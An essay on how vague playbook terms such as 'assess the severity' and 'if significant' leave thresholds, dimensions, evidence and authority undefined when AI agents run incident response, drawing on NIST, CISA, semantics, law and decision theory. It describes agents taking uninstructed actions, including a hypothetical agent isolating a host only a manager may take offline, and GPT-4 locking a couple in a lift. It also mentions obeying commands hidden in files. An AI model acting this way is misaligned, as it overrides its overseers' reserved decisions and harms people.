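# Open evaluative terms in instructions for AI agents: "assess the severity" in incident response playbooks

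## What a playbook asks for when it says "assess the severity"

An incident response playbook is a written procedure for handling one type of incident, such as a suspected data leak or a ransomware infection. Organisations write playbooks so that whoever is on duty takes the same steps in the same order. Most steps are concrete, such as collecting particular logs or disabling an account. Others, such as "assess the severity" or "escalate if significant", depend on evaluative terms, words that call for a judgement against a standard that the playbook often doesn't include.

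Human responders have always filled that gap themselves. Security teams now also give playbooks to AI agents, in which case a language model has to fill it. Its severity assessment determines which machines go offline, who is called at night and what the organisation reports to the authorities.

### Incidents, playbooks and responders

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guideline, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. It defines an *event* as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An *incident* is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently" jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that violates or is about to violate law or security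 policy. Two parts of this definition cause problems later. An occurrence can be an incident before it has done any harm, and an act that somebody had the authority to perform may not be an incident.

Nelson and colleagues describe playbooks as actionable steps "for people to perform" in particular situations, and point readers to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for civilian federal agencies, as an example. According to SCULI, a British academic project on the security of large infrastructures, playbooks are often ordinary prose or flow charts, typically printed and kept in the operations centre. Sleeba C and Nath (2026) survey several machine-readable formats in *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* and observe that these mainly serve technical execution and do little to support reasoning about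 context.

The people who carry out playbooks are mostly incident handlers, either an organisation's own staff or a contractor's. Many work in a security operations centre, the team that watches the alerts. Their first job is triage, which means deciding whether to close an alert, investigate it or escalate it. Escalation means passing an incident to a person or team with more authority. (Nelson and colleagues, writing for NIST, instead use "escalation" for adding resources or changing time frames, and "elevation" for bringing in higher management.) The organisation's leadership has authority over the handlers and may keep for itself the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service.

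### How an agent carries out a playbook

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a log search or a command that isolates a machine from the network. The model plans a step, ordinary software around it executes the step, and the model adjusts its plan to the outcome. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop as the feature that separates an agent from a single prompt. One of the simple agents in *SOP-Bench* (2025), a test suite built on industrial standard operating procedures (written steps for routine work; a playbook is one kind), receives the text of the procedure and a task. When the model requests a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, for up to ten rounds.

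Security agents follow the same pattern with different tools. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a design in which one model receives the alert text and the results of an overview query. It proposes a plan for collecting evidence, chooses among four prepared database queries, may complete a less restricted query of its own, and searches the logs for keywords such as "failure". A second model gives a verdict on the incident, and its output can go back to the first model for another round.

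Orchestration tools have run predefined playbooks for years, as Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology firm Dariel, points out in IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026). But a conventional workflow engine cannot evaluate the condition "if significant". An engineer first has to replace the phrase with something a computer can test, such as a record count or a server name, and so supplies the missing standard, well or badly. A language model accepts the phrase as written, so the engineer no longer has to set a standard, and its absence may go unnoticed. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) mentions a system of this type, in which a model interprets natural-language playbook descriptions and branches on intermediate results.

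How far the agent may then act on its own depends on its configuration. Microsoft's documentation for its incident-handling agent describes two settings. The agent investigates and performs the mitigation under "Autonomous", the default, but proposes actions and waits for approval under "Review". Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* describes both arrangements from the analyst's perspective. In one example, a triage agent has returned the verdict "true positive" (a real attack) with high confidence, so the playbook has triggered the isolation of a host, which is either awaiting approval or already complete. In the other, the playbook has paused at a yes-no question about whether to escalate or close the case, and the analyst reads the agent's summary before choosing.

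### The severity step is a branch

In the NIST guideline, whoever receives an incident report first verifies that an incident has occurred, then estimates its severity and the urgency of a response. Nelson and colleagues call evaluating the risk and setting the priority "perhaps the most critical decision points" in the whole process. They are critical because containment, notification and escalation depend on the severity rating. A poor log search wastes a few minutes before the responder runs a better one, but an incident rated too low gets none of these responses until somebody looks again. Some duties apply regardless of severity. For example, CISA requires federal agencies to report every cybersecurity incident. Where a playbook does make an action conditional on severity, though, the person who rates the incident is also deciding whether to act, even if the step is labelled an assessment.

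An invented incident makes this easier to see. At 02:10 a billing service account, that is, an account used by the billing software and not by a person, copies 40,000 customer records to an unfamiliar address. The billing service is still up. The company has planned a data migration, and the migration could explain the copy. The playbook for suspected data leaks contains this line:

> Assess the severity. If significant, isolate the host and notify leadership.

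Isolation may stop the next 40,000 records from leaving if the copy is theft, but if it is the migration, isolation takes down a working billing service and interrupts the transfer halfway. To follow the playbook line, the responder has to answer at least five questions about the facts before choosing one of two actions.

| What the line leaves open | An answer that favours isolation | An answer that favours waiting |
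|---|---|---|
| Severity of what? | The harm that could follow if a thief has the records | The harm visible so far |
| On which dimensions? | Confidentiality of customer data | Availability of the billing service |
| From which threshold? | 10,000 records | 100,000 records |
| On how much evidence? | Nobody has explained the copy yet | Somebody has confirmed that it was unauthorised |
| On whose authority? | The responder on duty may isolate any host | Only a named manager may take billing offline |

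The wording allows any of these answers. A responder who isolates the host at 02:15 has followed the playbook, and so has one who writes "not significant, probably the migration" and moves on to the next alert.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

The five gaps are not all of one kind, and they do not all have the same remedy.

"Severity" is ambiguous in this line because it has two distinct meanings, how bad things are and how bad they could become. Two responders may agree on every fact of the billing case and still rate it differently because they are answering different questions. More investigation will not resolve this, but a short clarification will, such as "rate the worst plausible outcome, not the damage so far". "The host" is also ambiguous, though less so. It most naturally means the machine that runs the billing service, but a reader thinking about the traffic could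 take it to mean the machine at the unfamiliar address, which the company can probably block but not isolate.

A vague term remains vague after any ambiguity is resolved, because it has one meaning but no sharp boundary around what it covers. Suppose everyone agrees that "significant" refers to possible harm to customers from exposed data. A leak of forty million records is clearly significant, and a leak of one made-up test record clearly is not. Competent people would hesitate over some cases in between, even if they knew everything about the incident, because they have no threshold, the point on a scale at which a term starts to apply or an action becomes due. Asking the author may not help, since she may never have had a number in mind. Someone has to choose a threshold, and it will look arbitrary for cases close to it.

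An instruction is underspecified when it omits a requirement, so that several inconsistent behaviours all comply with it. This can happen even if every word is clear. "Assess the severity", for example, doesn't specify which dimensions to assess. Nelson and colleagues list examples of factors for evaluating risk, including the criticality of the asset, the impact on functions, the impact on data and recoverability. A responder who has such a list still needs a rule for combining the entries. Suppose two responders score the billing incident on a scale from 0 to 3, and both give it 3 for data, 0 for availability and 0 for financial loss. The highest score is 3 and the average is 1. If action starts at 2, the responder who uses the highest score isolates the host and the one who uses the average leaves it running, although they agree on every score.

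The amount of evidence is missing too. CISA calls for procedures for checking suspected incidents against authorised activity, such as an administrator using remote tools to install updates. The planned migration may be another case of authorised activity. Strictly, that possibility bears on whether there is an incident at all, not on how severe it is, since an authorised copy jeopardises nothing "without lawful authority". The playbook line has no separate step for that question, so the doubt ends up inside the severity rating. A rating of "medium" could then mean a moderate harm that has certainly occurred, or a very large harm that may turn out to be a scheduled transfer, and the manager who reads it in the morning cannot tell which.

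Authority is the gap that readers most easily overlook, because an imperative such as "Isolate the host" seems to give permission to whoever is reading. In many organisations it does not. NIST's guideline places the question of which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment in the incident response policy, a separate document. The line also does not specify whether leadership hears of the isolation beforehand, when it can still object, or afterwards.

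Omissions of this kind are hard to find by reading. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026), which deals with technical standards for communication protocols, attributes the difficulty to having to look for something that isn't there. A reviewer can underline a word like "significant" but not a missing sentence about evidence.

Using a number doesn't always make an instruction complete, either. Nakayama, Sota and colleagues (2026), in *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents*, discuss a purchasing procedure with a threshold of $250. Expenses under the threshold go to the purchasing manager, and those over it fall outside the procedure. They call the case of an expense of exactly $250 a classic ambiguity. On the definitions above, it looks more like underspecification, since "under" and "over" are both clear but no rule covers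 an expense equal to the threshold. The label matters less than the fact that the procedure's author had already put in a figure, as people usually recommend for vague terms.

The boundary between ambiguity and underspecification is somewhat unclear. One could say that whoever wrote the billing playbook used "severity" in two senses, or that she left out which harm to rate. A rough test is to ask her what she meant. If she answers at once, she had a definite meaning but worded it ambiguously. If she has to stop and think, the organisation has never decided which harm to rate, and reading the playbook more carefully won't settle it.

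### What the analyst has and the agent may not

An experienced analyst may still be able to follow this instruction. She might know that the database team has been preparing a migration for weeks and always runs such jobs at weekends. She may also recognise the address as the new hosting provider's. She remembers which incident last year led to a complaint because the night shift woke the finance director, and which led to a worse complaint because they didn't. If she is still unsure, she can phone someone. She has a standard for "significant" that nobody has written down but that colleagues have corrected many times.

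People who write procedures rely on this. Nakayama and colleagues point out that organisations keep their procedures short so that people can read and maintain them, and that the missing detail is part of experienced operators' tacit knowledge. SCULI describes the same in security operations centres, where people share context about particular systems informally, if at all, and don't document it. A terse severity step is therefore not necessarily careless, since one colleague wrote it for another.

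The instruction "assess the severity" works less well for any reader, human or machine, who lacks the analyst's background. Sleeba C and Nath write about police officers, often without much technical training, who arrive at a compromised office and have minutes to decide whether to take a system off the network. Public guidance doesn't settle the decision, since some advisories recommend an immediate shutdown against ransomware and others recommend isolating the system before powering it down. An agent is more like these officers than like the analyst, because although it may have been trained on far more general text about security than any of them have read, that text contains nothing about this company's migration.

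At 02:10 the agent has only the playbook, the alert, any further instructions from its operator and whatever its tools can reach. If the migration plan is in a ticketing system the agent can't access, the copy will look unexplained however many times it searches the logs. Likewise, the policy that only a manager may shut down billing won't constrain the agent unless someone has put it in the instructions or enforced it through permissions. A new colleague on a first night shift would probably call someone. The agent can do the equivalent only if its builders have given it a way to pause and a person to ask, and the playbook line doesn't specify when it should do so.

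An organisation can supply much of this. Slankamenac, quoted in IT-Online, says leadership must provide the authority by naming the processes that are too important to interrupt and those where an agent may act at once, accepting that "maybe one or two percent" of its actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand. Read access to the migration plan would help with the evidence, and a paging tool would let the agent contact the database team. The threshold is harder to supply because nobody has written it down, so the agent cannot find it by searching. The analyst keeps hers in her head, and whoever wrote the playbook may never have chosen one.

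## Why evaluative terms stay open: semantics, law and decision theory

Careful authors leave out a threshold partly because colleagues share background knowledge. Another reason is that words like "severe" work in conversation without a fixed boundary. Legal theorists add that an author may have good reasons to leave a term open. Decision theory provides a way to derive a threshold from the harm that wrong decisions would cause, without first settling what the word means.

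### A threshold that context supplies

"Severe" is a gradable adjective, meaning it orders things on a scale and has a comparative ("more severe"). On the usual analysis, such an adjective applies to anything that reaches a threshold on its scale. Sometimes the rest of the sentence fixes the threshold. *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* (Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pole that is "too long to fit in the rack", where the rack sets the threshold. "That pole is long" doesn't specify a threshold, so people may call a two-metre pole long beside shorter poles but not beside longer ones. According to the web-book chapter *Fixing free parameters*, semanticists agree that there is a threshold but leave open how context sets it.

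Some gradable adjectives depend less on context. "Empty" and "straight" have strict uses in which the threshold is the end of the scale, and "bent" has uses in which any bend is enough. In a test described by Xiang and colleagues, "completely empty" and "slightly bent" sound natural, while "completely long" does not. "Completely severe" sounds just as odd, so "severe" seems to belong with "long" and "heavy", whose thresholds are always uncertain. An author can therefore reduce the uncertainty by using a condition with a clearer threshold, such as "if any customer record has left the network". Even words with clear thresholds can be used loosely. A theatre owner complaining about poor ticket sales may call a theatre with a few occupied seats empty, but shouldn't do so to a detective asking whether a suspect was in the audience.

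Context also has to supply the comparison class, the set of things the speaker is comparing this one with. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives the example of "tall", which could mean tall for a young child or tall for a basketball player. The copy of 40,000 billing records may be the worst thing the night shift has seen all year, but it is small compared with the breaches that reach the newspapers. An analyst who has worked at the company for years will probably compare it with the company's own incidents. A language model was trained on a great deal of text about breaches elsewhere and may compare it with those.

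### How a listener infers the threshold

Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed a mathematical account of how listeners interpret open terms, using the Rational Speech Act framework. In this framework, a listener interprets a sentence by asking why a cooperative speaker would have chosen it. Scontras and colleagues introduce it with an example in which a speaker uses one word, "blue", to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A literal listener would assign equal probability to the two blue objects. A pragmatic listener reasons that a speaker who meant the circle would more likely have said "circle", and so assigns a probability of 0.6 to the blue square and 0.4 to the blue circle.

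Lassiter and Goodman's listener has two unknowns, the degree *s* (how bad the incident is) and the threshold *θ* (how bad an incident must be to count as severe). On hearing the utterance *u*, "it's severe", the listener infers both together:

P(*s*, *θ* | *u*) ∝ P(*u* | *s*, *θ*) × P(*s*) × P(*θ*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(*s*) is the listener's prior belief about how bad incidents usually are, and P(*θ*) starts out equal for all thresholds. P(*u* | *s*, *θ*) is the probability that a speaker would use the word, given the degree and the threshold. It rises with how much a literal listener learns from the word and falls with the effort of speaking.

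An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that 60% of a team's incidents do low harm, 30% medium and 10% high, and that a colleague can either say "severe" or stay silent. If a share *G* of incidents reaches the threshold for "severe", the word multiplies a literal listener's probability for the true degree of harm by 1/*G*. Suppose also that the effort of speaking cancels out a factor of 3, and that the speaker chooses the better option fairly consistently (a value of 2 for the framework's rationality parameter). The odds of saying "severe" instead of staying silent are then (1/(3*G*))².

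| Threshold for "severe" | Share of incidents that reach it | Chance that the speaker says "severe" of such an incident | Listener's probability for this threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low harm | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Medium harm | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| High harm | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.26 |

The last column is the product of the previous two, rescaled to sum to 1. The middle threshold has the highest value because a low threshold would make "severe" true of every incident and hardly worth saying, while a high one would make the word informative but rarely applicable. Hearing "severe" also raises the listener's probability of high harm from 0.10 to 0.40.

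The result depends heavily on the prior belief. Suppose a second team handles only serious cases, so its prior is 20% low, 30% medium and 50% high harm, and everything else is unchanged. The most probable threshold is now high harm, at 0.41. A medium-harm incident counts as severe with a probability of 0.74 in the first team and 0.59 in the second, although both teams use the same word and reason in the same way.

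People don't follow the model in every respect. Xiang and colleagues first asked 97 participants to pick the "most likely" of five pictured objects, such as candles of different heights, to find out which degrees people expect. In further experiments, participants judged whether an adjective was true of an object and estimated an object's degree from a description. The Lassiter-Goodman model and a related one by Ciyang Qing and Michael Franke matched the estimates of degree better than the judgements of truth, mainly because they predicted the thresholds poorly. In a playbook, "if significant" calls for a judgement of truth. The responder already has whatever facts about the incident the logs show, and needs the threshold.

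The billing case also differs from the model in that nobody has told the responder that this incident is severe. The author wrote a condition for future incidents without having any of them in mind, so the responder cannot work back from the author's choice of word to a particular case. Still, an author who writes "if significant" presumably expects some incidents to meet the condition and others not to. This rules out thresholds of one record and a billion records, but leaves both 10,000 and 100,000 possible.

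Qing and Franke's model fits the experienced analyst better. In it, thresholds are conventions that a community settles on because they help its members understand one another, so a speaker already knows roughly where the threshold lies before a conversation starts. The analyst's sense of "significant" has a similar origin, because colleagues have corrected it for years.

Language models can estimate such a threshold if someone supplies the background. In *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, a short program describing a tug-of-war game in which players' strength averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 20. They compared the thresholds for "Jack is strong" to which the model assigned high probability with those people chose on a slider. The two distributions were similar for "strong",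 "very strong" and other sentences without a negation. Only half of the sentences with negations matched, and the model set the threshold for "weak" too high. The model is several generations old, so its error on "weak" may not carry over to current systems. The experiment's design is more relevant here, because the prompt stated the distribution of strength, whereas the billing playbook contains no distribution of past incidents.

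### Several dimensions, several weightings

So far the example has treated harm as a single scale. Severity is closer to health, which has several dimensions. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden give the example of Suzy, whose health depends on her heart, her joints, her freedom from disease and more. They use the term "aggregation function" for a rule that combines these dimensions into an overall verdict. They argue that for many adjectives, a context will allow several such functions, and the word's meaning doesn't determine which one to use.

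According to Sassoon's *Tests of scale structure in multidimensional adjectives*, recent work adopts the intuitive view that speakers weight each dimension by its importance and add up the weighted degrees. Suppose two assessors use this method and both give the billing copy 3 out of 3 for confidentiality and 0 for availability. The first works in data protection and weights confidentiality at 0.7 and availability at 0.3, for a total of 2.1. The second runs the billing service and reverses the weights, for a total of 0.9. If "significant" starts at 2, only the first assessor isolates the host.

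D'Ambrosio and Hedden's argument suggests that the same problem would arise if responders were asked only to rank incidents and deal with the worst first, without applying a threshold. Compare the billing copy with an outage that scores 0 for confidentiality and 3 for availability. The data protection specialist ranks the copy first, 2.1 to 0.9, and the billing manager ranks the outage first by the same margin. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that neither item is at least as bad as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are more sympathetic to the view that one of them is, but that it is vague which. On either view, the word "severe" doesn't determine which incident a responder should handle first unless every reasonable weighting agrees, as when one incident is worse on all counts.

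### Rules and standards in law

Lawmakers have dealt with open terms for much longer than security teams. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this feature of general words *open texture*. He thought careful drafting would not remove it, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts. Their aims are also partly unsettled, since nobody has had to decide whether quiet in the park matters more than a child's enjoyment until the toy car turns up.

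Hart's second reason applies closely to the billing incident. The company wants to protect customer data and keep billing running, and on most nights it can do both. The copy at 02:10 may be the first event that forces it to choose. Replacing "significant" with "more than 10,000 records" would settle many cases, but another word, "leaked", would still have open texture. The threshold doesn't determine whether 40,000 records have leaked if the copied file is encrypted and the key has never left the company.

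In his economic analysis *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule, like a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, has its content before anyone acts. A standard, like a ban on driving at excessive speed, gets much of its content when a judge applies it to a driver. Rules take more work to write, because someone has to investigate and decide in advance. Standards take more work to use, because each judge has to investigate and decide again, and drivers have to guess at the result. Rules therefore tend to be the better choice for situations that come up often, and standards for those that are rare and varied.

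Invented figures can illustrate the frequency argument. Suppose that agreeing on a rule for data leaks takes 16 hours of staff time, and that the rule replaces 20 minutes of deliberation over each suspected leak with a 2-minute check of its conditions. The rule saves 18 minutes per case, so it takes about 53 cases to recover the 16 hours. A company with five suspected leaks a year would need more than a decade, so leaving the rule out of its playbook may have been sensible.

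There are also good reasons to leave terms open. A rule to isolate any host that sends over 10,000 records to an unfamiliar address would interrupt the planned migration and miss a thief who takes 9,000 a night. Kaplow would object that these are faults of simple rules. A more complex rule can include exceptions for scheduled transfers and a running total across nights, though it takes more work to draft. But its author can add provisions only for cases she has thought of, and attackers look for others. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), which also tests legal methods of interpretation on language models, gives two reasons for open wording: it lets a norm adapt to unforeseen circumstances, and it helps drafters who disagree to accept a common text. The second reason probably explains some playbooks too. The data protection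 specialist and the billing manager can both agree to "if significant" because each expects their own reading to be the right one.

He and colleagues add that the value of an open norm depends on the institutions around it. A judge's reading of a vague statute can be appealed, earlier decisions bind later ones, agencies issue more precise regulations, and courts can strike down a criminal law that gives people too little guidance. They find few counterparts to these institutions in the methods for training AI systems on written principles. In one of their examples, GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. Told that a deadly virus was spreading and that the authorities had ordered everyone to stay where they were, the model locked a couple in the lift. Later in the story, it let them out, reasoning that holding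 them longer risked more harm than good. The dialogue shows an agent turning an open word into a containment decision and later reversing it under the same wording, though a single conversation with an older model is little evidence of how often this happens.

Human analysts have informal versions of these institutions, such as the morning handover and the complaint about the woken finance director. An agent may start each incident with no record of the last one unless its builders provide one. It may also apply the severity step hundreds of times a day, which changes Kaplow's calculation. An agent may need only a few seconds for a decision that takes an analyst twenty minutes, so the company has less reason to write a rule to save thinking time. The company still bears the costs of mistakes and unpredictability. If a misplaced threshold costs 50 dollars per case in needless interruptions,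 an analyst with five cases a year loses the company 250 dollars and probably hears about it. An agent with 300 cases a day could lose it 15,000 dollars before anyone reads the log the next morning. Frequency therefore still favours a rule, at least for the kinds of incident that recur. For rare ones, the argument for judgement still holds, provided that somebody reviews the judgement.

### The threshold as a ratio of costs

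Decision theory can produce a number for the billing host without defining "significant", which neither the linguistic nor the legal account does. Let *p* be the probability that the copy is a leak, *L* the loss from leaving the host connected if it is, and *F* the loss from isolating the host if it isn't. Assume for simplicity that isolation prevents all of *L*, and that if the leak is real, the loss from the interruption itself is negligible.

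Leaving the host connected then has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and isolating it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The responder should isolate when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Suppose needless isolation costs $10,000 and an agent estimates *p* at 0.1 after reading the alert and the logs.

| Loss from a leak (*L*) | Threshold for *p* | Expected loss if the host stays connected | Expected loss if the agent isolates it | Better action at *p* = 0.1 |
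|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490,000 | 0.02 | 49,000 | 9,000 | Isolate |
| 40,000 | 0.2 | 4,000 | 9,000 | Leave connected |

The agent should act differently in the two rows because the losses differ, even though it has the same evidence, estimates the same probability and may understand "significant" in exactly the same way. A playbook author who responds to inconsistent decisions by defining "significant" more carefully could therefore be working on the wrong problem, because the agent may lack information about the losses rather than the word's meaning.

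Under the formula, isolating the host and notifying leadership also have different thresholds, so no single threshold for "significant" in the playbook line suits both. For isolation, *L* includes only the loss that isolation can still prevent. If the copy has finished and the host holds little else of value, *L* might fall to 5,000 dollars, which raises the threshold to 0.67, even though the harm from the 40,000 records already gone could be very large. For notification, if a needless call at night costs 200 dollars in lost sleep and goodwill, and late notice of a real leak costs 20,000, the threshold is about 0.01. At *p* = 0.1, the agent should therefore call leadership whether or not it isolates the host.

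Nobody knows these costs exactly, but rough figures are often enough. If *L* lies anywhere between 40,000 and 490,000 dollars, a *p* of 0.3 always justifies isolation and a *p* of 0.01 never does. The uncertainty about *L* matters only when *p* is between 0.02 and 0.2. In those cases the responder might do better asking the database team about the migration. An immediate and reliable answer would remove an expected loss of 9,000 dollars in the first row of the table and 4,000 in the second, less the cost of any data that leaks during the call.

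A more serious difficulty is that the formula takes *p* as given. An agent that reports 0.1 when the evidence supports 0.01 will isolate hosts needlessly, even if the company has estimated its costs carefully. Putting everything in dollars also does not settle the disagreement about weights. Someone has to price both an exposed record and an hour without billing, and the data protection specialist and the billing manager may disagree about those prices as they did about the weights. A company that counts only its own losses will have a lower *L*, and so a higher threshold for isolation, than one that also counts the harm to its customers.

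An organisation can still answer these questions more easily than "What does 'significant' mean?". The head of billing can probably estimate the cost of an hour's interruption, and the legal and customer teams can give a range for the cost of a leak. They are unlikely to be available at 02:10, so somebody has to ask them before the incident and put their answers where the agent can read them.

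## What playbooks, standards and laws say about severity

A company that needs a standard for "significant" can draw on what government agencies, standards bodies and lawmakers have written about incident severity, most of which an agent could read in seconds. Some of these documents give numbers, while others replace one open word with another or leave the decision to the organisation.

### Guidance that hands the criteria back

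In the NIST guideline, Nelson and colleagues tell responders to estimate severity but don't define severity levels. They recommend basing triage, escalation and decisions about when to start recovery on one set of risk factors, which can range "from simple to incredibly complex" depending on the organisation. They are firm that responders should not handle incidents in order of arrival. Each organisation chooses its own scale, weights and thresholds.

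They do indicate where an organisation should write its choices down. The incident response policy should include guidelines for estimating severity. A standardised method for calculating risk can supply criteria for bringing in more resources or higher management. An organisation should also define incident criteria in advance and declare an incident when events meet them. If the billing company has done this, the playbook line "assess the severity" may be shorthand for a standard in another document. This helps the agent only if the line names that document and the agent can open it.

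Under the guideline, responders should apply the incident criteria to the "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity and consider known false positives. A responder may therefore declare an incident before confirming every fact. But the guideline doesn't specify how probable an assumption has to be, so one responder can assume theft while another assumes the migration.

An agent that searches the guideline for severity levels will find "High", "Medium" and "Low" on almost every page. These labels rank how central each recommended activity is to incident response, not how severe an incident is.

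NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), the edition that this guideline replaced, was more specific. It defined four levels of functional impact. "Medium", for example, meant that the organisation could no longer provide a critical service to some of its users. It had separate categories for effects on information, such as a privacy breach, and for the effort of recovery. Under that guide, the billing copy would have no functional impact, but would be a privacy breach if it is a theft. The guide had no formula for combining the two, so it would have helped two responders describe the incident in the same way, but not decide whether to isolate the host. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of incident response now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for a single static publication to cover them.

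CISA's incident response playbook for federal agencies deals with doubt more directly. It covers confirmed malicious activity for which an agency has declared a major incident or for which one has "not yet been reasonably ruled out", so an agency that is unsure whether an incident is major keeps following the playbook. A private company could borrow this rule for its own severity step, but it would still have to decide what "reasonably" requires. The White House budget office defines a major incident as one likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to interests such as national security, the economy or public confidence, and applying that definition also takes judgement. For containment, the playbook lists considerations such as the effect on services and the preservation of evidence, and leaves the agency to balance them.

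### "Significant" actions by AI agents

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents that AI agents cause. NSA lists it as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, dated 16 October. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that "super intelligence" (SI) is the Trump administration's term for AI. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but companies that deploy agents can use it too.

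National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* centers on the "SI control incident", an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An agent carrying out a playbook could therefore cause one incident while responding to another.

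The agencies define an "uninstructed" action as one that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a file, the action counts as instructed. National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* both report this definition, but neither reports one for "significant". The billing playbook also leaves its evaluative term undefined.

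Suppose that at 02:15 the agent isolates the billing host, which only a named manager may take offline. One could argue that the playbook instructed this, since the line reads "If significant, isolate the host" and the agent judged the copy significant. But one could also argue that the agent broke a policy everyone in the company knows, and that "implicit" is in the definition to cover such cases. Even if the action was uninstructed, somebody still has to decide whether an hour without billing is significant. A "near-miss" is an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, so identifying one requires the same judgement and another about foreseeability.

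Other parts of the guidance depend less on such judgements. The agencies recommend shutdown policies for when a monitoring system fails or someone tampers with it, and software can check for at least the failures. They also recommend that organisations start or resume a training run, test or deployment only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, but they don't specify how much risk is acceptable. National Law Review lists "severity scoring" among the recommended preparations, along with drills and outside auditors, but doesn't describe a scale.

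MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update the guideline by Nelson and colleagues for AI. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and another may cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed the need for consistent terminology to classify incidents.

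### A formula for incidents

CISA's National Cyber Incident Scoring System goes further than any of this guidance, because it turns an assessment into a number from 0 to 100. CISA uses the score to triage incidents and allocate its own responders. An assessor picks one answer in each of eight categories, most of which resemble the factors that Nelson and colleagues list. Each answer has a value *v* and each category a weight *w*. The system multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products to give a sum *S*, then rescales it:

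Score = 100 × (*S* − *S*min) / (*S*max − *S*min)

*S*min and *S*max are the lowest and highest sums that the available answers allow. The weights and values depend on an organisation's own assessment of risk, so the billing company would have to choose them. In the invented figures below, values run from 0 to 10 and the weights add up to 20, so *S*min is 0 and *S*max is 200.

| Category | Weight | Value if the assessor treats the copy as theft | Value if the assessor waits for confirmation |
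|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Observed activity | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Location of the activity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Type of attacker | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Information impact | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Recoverability | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Dependence of other sectors | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Potential impact | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **96** | **45** |
| **Score** | | **48** | **22.5** |

The formula fixes how the dimensions are combined, so two assessors can no longer differ because one takes the highest score and the other an average. But the totals in the two columns still differ by more than a factor of two. The whole difference comes from observed activity, information impact and recoverability, and the right answer for all three depends on whether the copy was a theft. CISA's system allows for this uncertainty by including an information impact answer for a loss that the assessor suspects but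 has not confirmed. Choosing that answer lowers the score, though, so the total still mixes the assessor's doubt with the harm.

The choice of weights can also change the decision. Suppose the company isolates hosts that score 50 or more. With the first assessor's values, the billing host scores 48 and stays connected. If the data protection specialist persuades the company to double the weight of information impact from 4 to 8, *S* rises to 120 and *S*max to 240, so the score becomes 50 and the company isolates the host. An average also lets a good result on one dimension make up for a bad one on another. The billing service is still running, which lowers the score of the copy but doesn't reduce the harm to the customers.

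CISA attaches priority levels to the scores, from "baseline" to "emergency". An incident at the "high" level is likely to have a demonstrable impact on matters such as public health, national security or public confidence, while one at the "low" level is unlikely to. These levels suit an agency that has to divide its responders among incidents across the country. The loss of 40,000 billing records could ruin a small company and still rank near the bottom. CISA's levels are public and carefully defined, but an agent that applied them to its employer's incidents would be rating national impact rather than harm to the employer.

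### A formula for vulnerabilities

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is better known, and agents are more likely to misuse it. It rates vulnerabilities (weaknesses in software or hardware that an attacker could exploit), not incidents. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains CVSS.

In version 4.0, published in 2023, an assessor first describes how an attacker could exploit the weakness. The metrics for this include whether the attack works across a network or requires physical access, and whether the attacker needs an account or a user's cooperation. The assessor then rates the effect of a successful attack on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for any systems beyond it. These base metrics determine a score from 0 to 10, which corresponds to a severity level.

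| CVSS score | Level |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | None |
| 0.1–3.9 | Low |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium |
| 7.0–8.9 | High |
| 9.0–10.0 | Critical |

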